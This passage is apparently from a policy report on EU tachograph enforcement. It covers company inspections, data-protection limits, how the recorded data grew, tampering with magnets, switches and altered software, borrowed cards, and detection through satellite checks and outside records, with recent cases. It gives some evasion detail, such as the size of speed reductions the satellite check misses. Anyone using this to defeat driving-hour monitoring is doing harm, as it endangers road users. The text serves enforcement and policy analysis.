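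Such an examination is the only one of these procedures that can show directly that someone has altered the hardware. But it takes the truck off its route and may delay a delivery, so officers can't examine every truck this way. They need a reason from the log or a radio warning to choose one.

### At the company

A company check works even when the driver has changed trucks. The inspector can ask for the earlier truck's vehicle unit data for that afternoon, which would show that nobody else's card was in the slot during the missing hour. That makes the driver who withdrew his card at 13:00 and put it back at 14:00 the obvious suspect.

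The inspector can do this because companies have to collect the data themselves. They copy records from driver cards and vehicle units, and the 2014 regulation requires them to give these downloads, along with printouts and paper discs, to any authorised officer who asks. The regulation leaves the frequency of downloads to other rules, but a company that never made any would eventually lose its older records as new data replaced them. The signature on each download lets an inspector check whether anyone has edited the company's copy. The inspector may also read any tachographs and cards on site.

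Besides storing the data, companies must train drivers to use the tachograph, check regularly that they use it correctly, and avoid giving them any direct or indirect incentive to misuse it. A bonus for deliveries that can't be made within the legal driving hours might count as such an incentive. Companies are liable for their drivers' infringements of the regulation, although member states may limit this liability to companies that have failed in such duties. The law therefore makes companies responsible for finding violations in records that could also incriminate them.

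A longer record lets inspectors apply rules that a roadside officer can't. According to the European Commission's summary, the EU's working-time directive for road transport allows up to 60 hours of work in a week if the average over four months is no more than 48 hours. Work includes loading, cleaning and maintenance as well as driving. The 56 days of records available at the roadside cover less than half of the four months. If a driver worked 58 hours in each of the last eight weeks, inspectors can tell only from the company's records whether he worked little enough in the previous two months to keep the average legal.

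In practice, company checks went much further back than roadside checks. According to the Commission's figures for 2019 and 2020, inspectors examined an average of about 69 working days per driver at company premises and about 19 per vehicle at the roadside, where drivers had to account for only 28 days at the time. They found about 1.8 offences per driver at companies and about one for every three vehicles at the roadside.

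Much of this difference comes from the number of days checked rather than the number of offences found per day. Per 100 working days, inspectors found 2.6 offences at companies and 1.8 at the roadside. But missing or deficient records of driving time made up 40% of the offences at companies and only 18% at the roadside. Without those offences, the rates would be about 1.6 and 1.5. Even this small gap might not reflect the method, because the law requires member states to rate companies by risk, and inspectors may have chosen companies they already suspected. Roadside checks were better at finding problems with the tachograph itself, as expected given that officers there have the truck to examine. These problems made up 13% of offences at the roadside and 3% at companies.

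Missing records point to a weakness in inspection on demand. Offences involving driving-time records made up 69% of those that Italian inspectors found at companies. The Italian authorities' explanation was that fines for missing records were so low that drivers and companies would rather claim not to have them than risk much higher fines for what they contained. A seal and a digital signature can't prevent this, because someone can still withhold or lose an intact record. The penalty for failing to produce a record has to be at least as high as the penalty for the worst offence it might reveal.

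### Limits on purpose and the employer's access

A year of tachograph data shows when and where a named person started and finished work each day, and how long they rested in between. The 2014 regulation therefore requires member states to ensure that personal data is processed only to verify compliance with the regulation and a fixed list of other transport laws. It also requires manufacturers to design tachographs for privacy, and allows only the data needed for these checks to be processed. Police who wanted to know whether a driver had been near a burglary could not rely on these provisions to search his tachograph, although they might have other legal powers.

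A smart tachograph checks its motion sensor against satellite positions, which would add up to a complete route if the device kept them. The regulation lets the tachograph store these positions temporarily, but bars every user from seeing them and requires the device to delete them automatically when they are no longer needed. An inspector can therefore learn that the motion sensor and the satellite data did not match without learning the truck's complete route.

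Lawmakers wrote several of these limits after advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that advises EU institutions on new laws. In its opinion on the Commission's 2011 proposal for a smart tachograph, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2011) warned that satellite positioning would make it possible to monitor drivers' whereabouts constantly, and that remote reading would take place without their knowledge. It accepted both technologies but asked for more safeguards, most of which appear in the final law:

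| What the supervisor recommended | What the 2014 regulation does |
| --- | --- |
| A complete list of the data that authorities may read remotely | Lists 11 types of data |
| No automatic fines after a remote reading | Bans them |
| The categories of recorded data in the law itself, not only in a technical annex | Lists seven categories |
| Use of the data by other vehicle systems only if the driver freely agrees | Requires the driver's verifiable consent before an outside device can access personal data |
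| A seat for the supervisor at the Tachograph Forum, where experts discuss technical changes | Requires an invitation to the supervisor |
| A privacy assessment before each new technology | No article requires one |

The supervisor wanted the categories in the law itself because the Commission can update technical annexes without the full legislative procedure. Putting the categories in an annex would have left drivers less certain about what the device recorded. The supervisor also feared that manufacturers would develop designs that were bad for privacy while they waited for new specifications.

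The limits on the state do much less to protect drivers from their employers. The regulation lets a company read a driver's record at any time, without suspicion, a warrant or a roadside stop, so that it can meet its legal obligations, which include regular checks. "Local" storage therefore partly means storage by the employer, who decides on the driver's shifts, bonuses and dismissal. Drivers have a right to copies of the data that the company downloads from their cards, which could help them dispute the employer's account of their hours.

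The supervisor argued that employers should not be allowed to install devices whose main purpose was to follow employees remotely and in real time. The regulation requires the driver's consent for the tachograph's own link to outside devices. The supervisor recognised that this is a weak safeguard, because an employer can pressure a driver to agree. The consent requirement also covers only data from the tachograph, so it doesn't stop a company from fitting its own satellite tracker, which general data-protection law would have to govern.

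### How the record grew

The current tachograph records and transmits considerably more than the supervisor assessed in 2011:

| | Commission's proposal, 2011 | Law as adopted, 2014 | After the 2020 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions the tachograph keeps | Start and end of the working day | Also after every three hours of driving | Also at border crossings, loading and unloading |
| Types of data for remote reading | No complete list | 11 | 12 |
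| Normal time limit for keeping data from a remote reading | 2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Days before the current one that a driver must account for | 28 | 28 | 56 |

The tachograph's permitted uses also grew. In 2011, the European Data Protection Supervisor identified three main laws that the device helped to enforce, on driving time, working time and speed limiters. Since August 2020, the regulation has listed ten. The additions cover who may run a transport company, access to the haulage and coach travel markets, transport that combines road with other means, and the conditions of posted workers, whom a company sends temporarily to another member state.

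Some of the changes, such as the 56-day record, serve the tachograph's original purpose. But records of border crossings and unloading points are little use for judging whether a driver is tired. They help inspectors check how many domestic jobs a foreign haulier has done in a country, or whether posting rules apply to its driver. The European Commission says openly that these functions extend enforcement to such matters. A driver who accepted the device as a safety measure now also carries evidence about the employer's commercial operations.

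Local storage did not prevent this growth, and a common device in every truck may have encouraged it. Once trucks have a sealed recorder with a clock, a satellite receiver and a radio link, adding a new type of data costs much less than building a separate inspection system. From the start, the European Commission's specification has required the radio equipment to be able to carry other information, such as the truck's total and axle weights, so that inspectors can also enforce weight limits.

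The 2014 law gives a complete list of 11 types of data for remote reading, but some of the 19 fields in the specification, such as whether a second driver's card is in the slot, have no exact counterpart on it. The law requires the data to "relate to" the listed items, which leaves some room for interpretation. In 2020, lawmakers added a twelfth type, for exceeding the maximum driving time. They kept the wording that limits remote reading to trucks with a "potentially manipulated or misused tachograph", even though a tachograph that has been neither manipulated nor misused can show that a driver has driven for too long. It is unclear whether evidence of excessive driving time alone would allow an authority to keep the data for more than three hours.

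Legal limits have slowed this expansion and made it visible, but they have not stopped it, and a future majority could amend them again. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to amend the regulation in public to add the new positions and purposes. The same amendment bars the Commission from using its technical rules to make smart tachographs record additional data. The tachograph still records positions at certain points rather than the whole route, and a remote reading still can't by itself result in a fine.

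Storing the record in the truck therefore did not keep it small, but it does protect privacy in a narrower way. Local storage limits how many people's data the state holds at any time and how much past data it can use for a new purpose. If all trucks had uploaded their positions to a central database since 2019, lawmakers who approved new uses in 2020 could have let authorities search the past movements of every driver at once. With tachographs, an authority has to stop a truck or visit a company, and it may find only what the device, the card and the company's files still contain. The owner of an AI chip that stores its own compliance log could expect similar protection. Local storage would limit bulk searches of the chip's past use, but it would not stop governments from requiring the next version of the chip to log more.

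Remote reading could weaken even this protection, because each query takes so little effort. If every motorway had permanent radio readers that queried every truck, authorities would receive something close to routine reports, and the main remaining difference would be the duty to delete them within three hours. The Commission's specification for the first version provides only for readers that officers aim by hand, set up temporarily at the roadside or carry in a vehicle. Bulgaria, with seven antennas, is far from constant surveillance, but this depends on budgets and technical rules as well as on where the tachograph stores its data.

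## Magnets, electronic devices and altered software

Remote readings, roadside checks and company checks all depend on what the vehicle unit has recorded. The signature exposes later editing, so a driver who wants to hide three hours at the wheel does better to make the unit record them as rest, for instance by using a magnet to stop the motion sensor from detecting movement.

This is *false input*, in which an intact recorder receives a wrong signal, then signs and stores a false record. Nobody has to break any encryption or steal a key. Some people instead alter the recorder itself by changing the vehicle unit's software or circuits. If the altered unit can still use its private key, the inspector still gets a false log with a valid signature.

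| Where the interference occurs | What it does | What still looks normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the motion sensor | Hides the truck's movement from the sensor | The sensor's encrypted messages and the signature |
| In the cable | Lowers or removes the speed signal | The signature, though the vehicle unit may detect that its pulse count differs from the sensor's |
| In the vehicle unit | Makes the unit record rest on command | The signature, and possibly the unit's own error log |

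### From the cable to the gearbox

The oldest of these electronic devices was fitted in the cable. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Monitoring and Metering* (2020) describes one that British police had found on an analogue tachograph. Anderson, a security engineer, had studied the planned digital tachograph for the British government in 1998. The device was labelled as a voltage regulator, and the driver controlled it with a key fob. The first press lowered the recorded speed by 10%, the second by 20% and the third to zero, and a fourth restored the true signal. Police who stopped a speeding truck but couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar.

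Digital tachographs encrypt the sensor's data partly to defeat devices that interfere with the cable. Encryption made this interference harder but did not ensure that the sensor measured the vehicle's real movement. According to Anderson, the people who had sold the cable devices began selling a box that imitates a gearbox. The genuine sensor measures the box's movement and sends correctly encrypted data to the vehicle unit.

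A magnet near the sensor could have much the same effect for far less money. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) summarises a 2007 study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that described three types of attack: devices in the cable, changes to the sensor's circuit, and strong magnetic fields that keep the sensor from detecting motion.

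Magnets became a public scandal in the Netherlands the following year. De Jong (2008), in *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud*, reported that a television programme had alleged that drivers could easily stop the tachograph from recording. A union had made the practice public after one of its members faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet. The union suggested that such fraud was common, but almost all the officials the trade magazine Commercial Motor interviewed thought it was less widespread. The article gives no figures for either view. The threat of dismissal shows that employers sometimes want a false record even when the driver does not.

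De Jong also mentions a less dramatic use of magnets. During a rest period, a driver might need to move the truck 100 yards to be unloaded, which would interrupt the rest and could lead to a fine. A magnet could hide the movement, so a driver could have a reason to falsify the record even without wanting to drive through the night.

The British vehicle inspectorate responded in Commercial Motor's *If you fiddle with the electronics on a truck* (2009), saying that tampering was easy to spot and that it was chairing an EU-wide group on how to detect it. But the inspectorate was trying to deter drivers, and the European Commission was less confident two years later. A workshop could find the devices, but the Commission's assessment noted that officers had difficulty seeing them at the roadside because the devices and the sensors were hard to reach.

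### What the 2009 amendment changed

The Commission changed the technical rules in December 2009, citing the Joint Research Centre's 2007 study. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), a new motion sensor had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to any field that disturbed it. If it reacted, the vehicle unit would record a sensor fault. This made a simple magnet much less useful. But a sensor fault can also mean a component has broken, so an officer who finds one in the log still has to find the cause. The rule also did nothing about devices that act on the vehicle unit.

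The amendment's other main measure required a second source of motion data, independent of the sensor. The Commission's 2011 assessment lists satellite positioning, mobile-phone positioning and moving parts of the vehicle as possible sources. If the sensor reports zero speed while another source shows movement for more than a minute without interruption, the vehicle unit must record a "vehicle motion conflict". Someone hiding a journey therefore has to interfere with both sources.

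The requirement applied only when the reported speed was zero. If a device lowered the reported speed without bringing it to zero, the vehicle unit was allowed to record a conflict but did not have to. This was a sensible priority for enforcing driving times, which a lower recorded speed does not change, but it left a gap for drivers who wanted to hide speeding.

The amendment also said that the vehicle unit should not store motion conflicts on the driver's card. An officer who read only the card would miss the most direct evidence of false input. According to the European Commission, officers at the time often checked only the card, because downloading it took one to five minutes and downloading a vehicle unit could take 15 to 60.

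Workshops now also had to look for manipulation devices at each inspection and keep any findings about devices or broken seals for at least two years. If the log contained events that might threaten security, they had to compare the identity of the sensor on the gearbox with that of the sensor paired with the vehicle unit. This comparison would reveal a swapped sensor, provided that the workshop was honest.

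The largest gap was the delay in fixing a known weakness. The magnetic and second-source requirements applied from 1 October 2012, about five years after the Joint Research Centre's study. The amendment did not require anyone to replace a working tachograph, so a truck that entered service in 2011 could keep its older sensor. Even trucks working abroad had until the end of 2024 to replace the older digital models, as the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) confirms. Some tachographs could therefore remain in international use for 17 years after the Commission's researchers described their weakness in 2007.

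The Commission's 2011 assessment expected the new rules to make manipulation more complicated, "but not impossible". The assessment also drew on a second Joint Research Centre study, from 2010, of how well inspectors could detect fraud. The study found that there was no common European standard for seals, that some were fragile and easy to forge, and that people could buy fake ones online.

The 2010 study also found that digital tachographs recorded only the country where a driver started and ended the day, whereas drivers with paper discs had written down the places. The country alone was almost useless for checking whether the distance and driving time were plausible. Inspectors wanted the places recorded again so that they could reconstruct the route.

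### Comparing the sensor with satellites

From 2019, the smart tachograph brought back the record of places, now made automatically, and added a standard way to compare the motion sensor with satellite data. Daniele Borio of the Joint Research Centre and his co-authors tested this comparison in *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph*, published in Inside GNSS. The vehicle unit compares the two speeds at least every ten seconds, which gives 30 differences over five minutes. It discards the six largest, averages the other 24 and records a motion conflict if the average is more than 10 km/h.

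Discarding the largest differences prevents false alarms when the truck enters a short tunnel or the satellite receiver briefly makes an error. It delays detection only slightly. If a truck is travelling at a steady 80 km/h and its motion sensor suddenly reads zero, each new comparison shows a difference of about 80 km/h. The first six don't count, but after nine or ten, or about a minute and a half, the average exceeds the threshold. A device that hid three hours of driving in this way should leave a conflict in the log almost from the start.

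The researchers recorded about eight hours of driving on the Joint Research Centre's campus in Italy and drove repeatedly along about 130 kilometres of motorway near Turin and Milan. The tests produced no false alarms. The average difference stayed below 1.5 km/h with a good receiver and below 2 km/h with a cheap smartphone, including on a journey through a 670-metre tunnel, so the 10 km/h threshold left honest drivers a wide margin.

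They also altered the data to see which changes the test would detect. A delay of more than about five seconds between the two sources triggered a conflict. This makes it less useful to attack the satellite receiver with a known method, replaying signals received at another time or place. The replayed journey would have to match the motion sensor's data almost second by second, so the attacker would have to control both the satellite signal and the sensor data.

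Small reductions in one of the two speeds went undetected. Someone could lower it by 20% at 50 km/h, or by 12.5% at 80 km/h, without exceeding the threshold.

These results support the design of the test, but they don't show how well it resists the devices that people sell. The researchers used three cars rather than a truck, took the vehicle's speed from its diagnostic system rather than a tachograph's sensor, and simulated the manipulation in the data. The vehicle unit also performs the comparison itself, so if someone has altered its software, it may receive two contradictory speeds and record nothing. Galileo's message authentication can't prevent this.

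EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* lists greater resistance to tampering and easier software updates among the advantages of the second-version smart tachograph. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates*, a list of models with known vulnerabilities, includes 2026 entries for second-version devices from two manufacturers, Continental and Stoneridge. It gives the affected software versions but doesn't describe the flaws or show whether anyone had exploited them.

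The updates became mandatory for Continental's device on 15 July 2026 and for Stoneridge's on 1 September, but owners can wait until the next periodic inspection. A truck inspected on 14 July 2026 could therefore legally run the vulnerable software until July 2028. Stoneridge said it would pay for its updates, while Continental's tachograph business, now called AUMOVIO, sold vouchers for them, according to trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*. The International Road Transport Union objected that companies had bought approved devices and should not have to pay for flaws discovered later. Companies that must pay for a repair that doesn't benefit them have a reason to delay it as long as the law allows.

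### Recent cases

Police and inspectors were still finding magnets, the simplest method of tampering, in 2026. Greek police arrested a truck driver in Elefsina in November for using one, according to Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026). Libertatea's *Șofer de TIR din Bacău prins cu „telecomanda* (2026) reports that Romanian police found another case in Mureș county in February, during a week of coordinated checks across Europe.

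A Spanish case shows how officers can prove that a magnet caused a false record. trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* reports that the Guardia Civil stopped a truck near Santiago that they had just seen moving, and found that its tachograph was recording rest. They found a magnet near the gearbox and sent the truck to an authorised workshop. With the magnet in place, the tachograph recorded rest while the truck moved, but it worked normally without the magnet. The officers reported both the driver and the company's manager for suspected document forgery.

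Other drivers used a switch in the cab. Vezess' *Nem akármit találtak a NAV-osok egy kamionban* (2026) reported in June that Hungarian customs officers had stopped an overweight Latvian truck at a weighing station and found a cable harness connected to a toggle switch in a dashboard compartment. When they had the driver make a test run around the car park, the speedometer showed the true speed but the tachograph recorded rest. The company paid fines totalling 740,000 forints the same day. The officers had searched the cab because of the truck's weight, not its tachograph, so they might have missed the switch if the load had been lighter.

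According to trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine*, officers noticed irregular driving and rest times in the records of a truck first registered less than two weeks earlier. They measured the control unit's power consumption and concluded that the unit was no longer in its original condition. A workshop confirmed this, and a search of the cab revealed a hidden switch. The driver and his Turkish employer denied the allegations, but police said they had caught the same company using an identical system that July.

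The article doesn't identify the tachograph model, and a new truck doesn't necessarily have the newest one, because Turkey is outside the EU. Most of these reports also omit the model, so they show that manipulation continues but not which countermeasure failed. The trucks with magnets may have had tachographs from before 2012, which are still legal on many domestic routes.

Remote controls work on the same principle as switches. Romanian police found one in a truck in Bacău county after downloading data from the card and the vehicle unit and noticing signs of manipulation. Trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301* reports that French gendarmes found a tachograph that had not recorded 333 kilometres, more than half the distance the truck had travelled. The driver handed over a remote control and admitted using it to hide driving time.

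Evidence of altered software is thinner. FleetGO, a company that sells fleet-management products, describes a Polish case in which someone had loaded unofficial software onto the tachograph, allowing the driver to falsify the working time by pressing a combination of keys. A vendor's account is weaker evidence than a police report or a court judgment, but this method would be particularly hard to detect because it needs no separate switch or remote control in the cab. Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that Danish police found an illegal tachograph in a German-registered truck in November 2026. The driver had also made sixteen trips without inserting his card, and the police fined him 108,000 kroner, about €14,500.

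Few drivers could build such equipment themselves, but they can buy it. The Commission's 2011 assessment already mentioned commercial products designed for the purpose. In 2016, Belgian police stopped two men who were driving to a transport company with manipulation devices and software in their car. A court in Veurne later found that they belonged to an organised group, which had supplied at least three other Belgian companies by 2018, trans.info reported. A group that sells to many companies can afford to study a new tachograph, and can then sell any method that works to people with no technical knowledge.

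Sweden has changed its criminal law to reach these suppliers. Since 1 August 2026, people who make, develop, own, distribute or sell manipulation devices have faced a fine or up to a year in prison, according to trans.info. The law also covers anyone who uses a vehicle fitted with such a device. This should make cases easier to prove, because the police can rely on the device itself without having to show that the driver switched it on during a particular journey.

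### Effects on brakes, gearboxes and speed limiters

Other systems in a truck also depend on detecting whether it is moving. German police said the hidden switch in the new truck disabled the anti-lock brakes, adaptive cruise control and electronic stability programme (which helps prevent skids) because the vehicle wrongly registered as stationary. A driver who used the switch to avoid a rest period would be tired and have less help from the brakes in an emergency.

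Commercial Motor had published similar warnings in 2008. According to de Jong, a magnet might make some automatic gearboxes shift down to first gear. A very strong one might disable the anti-lock brakes, apply the parking brake or halve the engine's power. These possible effects were not findings from accidents, and they depended on the magnet's strength and the make of truck. The British inspectorate repeated the warnings but admitted that nobody knew exactly what might go wrong.

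The side effects vary with the device. In the Hungarian test run, the speedometer still showed the true speed, so it was receiving the correct signal, and the device may have affected only the tachograph. That would be safer for other road users but would leave less evidence.

Making manipulation dangerous doesn't necessarily deter it. Anderson recounts that drivers of trucks with analogue tachographs used to replace the tachograph's fuse with a blown one. One manufacturer tried to discourage this by putting the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse, but many drivers still swapped it to get home sooner, which left their trucks without anti-lock brakes.

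Anderson notes that the speed limiter gets its signal from the tachograph, so a driver who wants to go faster has a reason to interfere with the device that also records his hours. He calls this a design error, because one attack defeats both systems and so attracts people who might have cared about defeating only one. The shared signal also weakens the tachograph as a check on the limiter. If both receive the same false speed, the limiter lets the truck go too fast and the tachograph records a legal speed.

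### The traces that manipulation leaves

A false signal usually has to begin and end, and the recorded speed may then change faster than is physically possible. If a device switches on at 80 km/h, the recorded speed may fall to zero within a second. A real truck would have to brake at more than twice the acceleration of gravity to do that. When the device switches off, the truck appears to jump from a standstill to motorway speed. The European Commission lists such unrealistic changes among the signs officers can look for, along with broken seals and recorded events.

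These signs disappear with the detailed speed record, after 24 hours of movement. A driver who switches the device on and off at a standstill produces no jump. The physical evidence can disappear even sooner. According to the Joint Research Centre's 2010 study, officers in France who stopped a suspicious truck at night had to wait until morning for a workshop to examine it, and the driver could remove the device overnight if they didn't immobilise the truck.

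A motion conflict can stay in the log for months. The vehicle unit also records which cards were in the slots, so an inspector can connect the conflict to a driver. But some events are ambiguous. Anderson found that one vehicle unit used the same code for pairing with a new sensor as for a power cut, so the code could mean that someone had replaced the sensor or only that a mechanic had disconnected the battery.

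Other parts of the truck may keep their own logs. ITS International's *Slovenian police get smart with truckers* describes officers who connect a diagnostic computer to a suspicious truck's electronics and read the times of past errors. In most cases, they found many errors from the late evening or night, when the driver was supposedly asleep in a parked truck. The truck had probably been moving while a device disabled some of its systems. The errors this caused therefore formed a second record, which the driver had not thought to falsify.

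Witnesses and road equipment can also contradict the tachograph. The Spanish officers had seen the truck move. On a German motorway near Sinsheim, witnesses reported a truck travelling at about 140 km/h through roadworks. Its tachograph had recorded speeds of up to 156 km/h, according to trans.info. Police suspected manipulation there too, although the record supported the witnesses' account.

Inspectors can use outside records to look for violations without having to find a tampering device or understand how it works. Anderson reports that Italian authorities used the times at motorway toll booths to prosecute drivers whose average speed was too high. Dutch inspectors preferred to visit companies and compare tachograph records with delivery documents, timesheets and fuel purchases. In Britain, officials checked a sample of recorded journeys against the national network of number-plate cameras,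 and looked more closely at a company if they found discrepancies.

### A truck at rest, seen 200 kilometres away

Suppose a driver leaves at 09:00 and drives at an average of 80 km/h until 17:00. From 13:00 to 16:00, a hidden device makes the vehicle unit record rest. At 15:30, a toll gantry photographs the truck's number plate 200 kilometres beyond where it supposedly stopped. The truck normally uses 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres.

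| Record | What it shows | Depends on the false signal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle unit | 5 hours of driving, 3 hours of rest, 400 km | Yes |
| Driver card | The same hours of driving and rest | Yes |
| Toll gantry | The truck on the motorway at 15:30 | No |
| Fuel purchases | About 192 litres, enough for 640 km | No |
| Satellite positions, if the tachograph is a smart one | Start and end of the day 550 km apart in a straight line | No |

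The tachograph recorded four hours of driving, a three-hour break and one more hour of driving, which is legal. The driver had actually driven for eight hours without a break, when the limit is 4½ hours.

Comparing the card with the vehicle unit would expose a driver who had taken out his card, but it wouldn't reveal the false signal. The vehicle unit wrote both records from that signal, so they agree. Both signatures are also valid, because they confirm only which devices produced the data.

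Those two records conflict with the ones that don't depend on the motion signal. The toll record may have no digital signature, but it is better evidence on this point because the driver's device had no effect on the gantry's camera. An inspector would still have to rule out a misread number plate, a copied plate or a breakdown lorry carrying the truck. The photograph might settle this. The fuel purchases would also make an innocent explanation less likely, since the truck used 72 litres more than it needed for the recorded distance.

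If the truck had an older digital tachograph, the inspector would have no positions to compare and might never suspect anything without toll or fuel records, which a roadside officer is unlikely to have. With a smart tachograph, the start and end positions alone would reveal the problem, because a truck can't drive only 400 kilometres between two points that are 550 kilometres apart in a straight line.

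A smart tachograph should also have recorded a motion conflict within about two minutes of the start of the false rest period. That entry shows the time and which card was in the slot. If the entry is missing, the inspector has reason to suspect something more serious than a magnet, either that someone also falsified the satellite signal or that the vehicle unit no longer works as its manufacturer intended. The inspector should then send the truck to a workshop before the driver can remove the evidence.

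## Borrowed cards, dishonest workshops and ageing keys

A driver can falsify a tachograph record by using a colleague's card, without a magnet or hidden switch. The sensor measures the truck's movement correctly, the vehicle unit stores it and the signature is valid, but the hours are recorded under the wrong name. Signatures make records hard to edit afterwards, so inspectors must instead trust the authorities that issue cards, the workshops that calibrate and seal the equipment, and the bodies that guard the keys. If one of them is careless or corrupt, a false record can pass every technical check.

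### Anderson's predictions

Ross Anderson warned the British government about these weaknesses in 1998, when the digital tachograph was still a prototype. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* concluded that the planned system would be extremely vulnerable to mass forgery of smart cards and to system-level manipulation, and that control of drivers' hours could break down on a large scale. According to Hansard (1998), the record of the British parliament, the government had secured an amendment to the EU regulation so that no tachograph could be approved unless it resisted attempts to alter drivers' hours, in tests run by experts who knew the latest tampering techniques.

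Anderson began with the frauds that courts already knew about. In a British survey of 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences, about 70% involved no tampering. His example is a company that sends a truck each way every day between Dundee and Southampton, a ten-hour drive. This legally takes four drivers, but the company uses two. They meet at Penrith, swap trucks, insert new paper discs and drive home. A driver who is stopped by an officer shows today's disc for the trip from Penrith and yesterday's for the trip to Penrith, as if he had spent the night there, and hides the others.

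A driver card should stop this trick, called ghosting, because the card follows the driver from truck to truck. But Anderson pointed out that old and new tachographs would coexist for perhaps 15 years. A company could run one truck of each kind, and the driver could record part of the day on the old truck's disc and the rest on the driver card. A driver with two cards could do the same using only digital tachographs.

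Anderson based his warning about forgery on pay television. All the smart cards in a broadcaster's system held the same secrets, so pirates who extracted them from one card could forge others for mass sale. The broadcaster BSkyB had to replace all its cards about once a year. Criminals had shown less interest in mobile-phone cards because each held its own secret, so breaking one gained them little. The tachograph system was supposed to use digital signatures, but its documents left too little room on the card for the keys, so Anderson concluded that the prototype relied on shared secrets. He expected people to copy workshop cards and sell them at ferry terminals and transport cafes.

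| Anderson's prediction in 1998 | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| People will forge cards and sell them widely | Anderson's later textbook chapter and the Commission's 2011 assessment discuss lent and duplicate cards, but not a mass trade in forged ones |
| Companies will pair an old truck with a new one to hide hours | Anderson considers this borne out |
| Drivers will destroy cards that hold awkward records, then use the 15 days they may drive without one | The chapter describes the method and says a truck's own 24-volt supply is enough |
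| Workshop cards will make records disappear | The chapter says that winding the clock back two days made the entries for those days unreadable |
| Criminals will alter tachographs or build bogus ones | Police have reported illegal tachographs, and a vendor describes altered software |
| Corrupt fitters will undermine the new protections | Inspection bodies still questioned the trustworthiness of workshops in 2011 |

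In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson writes that he had "mostly predicted the problems correctly", but he was judging his own work, and some of the evidence is thin. About 20% of the fleet had digital tachographs by 2008, somewhat more than he would have expected. He took this as a sign that companies were fitting the digital devices early because these were easier to cheat. The European Commission's figures give that idea little support. Ordinary replacement, at about 400,000 new vehicles a year, would have put 1.6 million digital tachographs on the road within four years of their introduction in 2006, and manufacturers reported just over 1.5 million.

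The mass forgery Anderson feared does not seem to have happened, probably in part because each card in the system that entered service had its own private key. He had recommended cards that could do this. The Commission wrote in 2011 that enforcement bodies widely considered the digital tachograph a great improvement on the paper disc, but Anderson concluded in 2020 that it wasn't an improvement. Neither could prove the point with numbers, because the Commission had no historical data on fraud and, according to Anderson, nobody had collected statistics comparing the two types of tachograph.

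### Lent and duplicate cards

In 2011, misuse of cards appeared to be the largest category of tachograph fraud. TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, two European associations of police and inspection bodies, told the European Commission that it made up about 40%. They put magnets and similar devices at about 30% of tachograph offences. Both figures were informal estimates, and they may not be shares of the same total, since not every offence is a fraud. They probably also depend on which methods officers found easiest to spot. But they suggest that encrypting the sensor's signal had not stopped an easier way to cheat, which was to misuse cards.

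Getting a second card was not difficult. According to the Commission, people who didn't need their cards seemed willing to hand them over. Anderson mentions borrowing from friends who usually drive vehicles under 3.5 tonnes, which don't need a tachograph on most journeys. A driver could also report a card lost or stolen and get a replacement, or apply in two countries. Anderson gives the hypothetical example of a Jean Moulin who applies in both Toulouse and Antwerp.

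National authorities use a messaging system called TACHOnet to ask each other whether an applicant already has a card. In early 2011, Denmark and Portugal weren't connected to it. Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of the queries it received, and 20 countries missed the 98% target. An authority that got no answer couldn't tell whether the applicant already had a card.

The 2014 regulation made these checks a legal duty. The current version (European Union, 2024) requires each country to keep a register of every driver's name, date of birth, driving licence number and card status, and to check for an existing card before issuing or replacing one. Officers may consult the register during an inspection. Drivers must apply in the country where they normally live, which usually means at least 185 days a year, so nobody can properly qualify in two countries at once. *Monitoring and Metering* dates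 compulsory data sharing through TACHOnet to 2018, but Anderson still thought the system didn't work very well. A driver who leaves out a middle name in one country may look like two people, although the licence number should help catch some of these cases.

Registers can't detect when a holder lends a valid card to someone else. The Commission considered merging the driver card with the driving licence, which people might have been less willing to lend, but the regulation kept them separate.

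Satellite positions can help expose a second card, because the first card will have a gap in its recorded journey. In November 2026, Austrian police stopped an Italian-registered truck near Innsbruck and noticed inconsistencies in its stored satellite data. The driver then produced a second card in another person's name and admitted using it to hide violations, according to Heute's *Polizei deckt bei Lenker-Kontrolle 130 Verstöße auf*. Officers analysed both cards and found 128 violations of the driving and rest rules.

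A borrowed card can also hide that someone shouldn't be driving at all. In February 2026, Danish police stopped a woman in Vejle who was using a man's card and discovered that a court had already banned her from driving cars and trucks. Transportnyhederne's *Kvinde skal i fængsel for at have kørt lastbil uden kørekort* (2026) reports that she faced 30 counts covering eight weeks. A court later sentenced her to six months in prison, of which she must serve 60 days, and fined the haulier 365,000 kroner. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reports that inspectors in The Hague found a driver in October who was using another person's card and lacked the compulsory professional qualification.

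Even a recorded change of cards may not prove who was driving. Libertatea's *Un șofer de TIR va plăti 1.350 de euro amendă* describes a Dutch case from 2023. A driver had been at the wheel for 9 hours and 4 minutes when he reached the Dutch border on his way home from Germany. Someone quickly swapped his card for his employer's, and the truck travelled another 63 kilometres in 53 minutes. The driver told inspectors that he had driven this last stretch himself because it was Friday and he wanted to get home, but he later claimed that his employer had taken over at the border.

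The tachograph data fitted both accounts. The court believed the first, reasoning that people who answer immediately have had less time to think about the legal consequences. It found the driver's supporting evidence too weak, including a handwritten trip sheet that didn't show when the employer had written it. The court upheld the penalty but cut it from €1,500 to €1,350 because the case had taken too long. Inspectors could see from the record where to look, but without the driver's first statement they might have struggled to prove the offence. The day's driving came to 9 hours and 57 minutes, which could have been legal on one card if he hadn't already used both of that week's ten-hour days.

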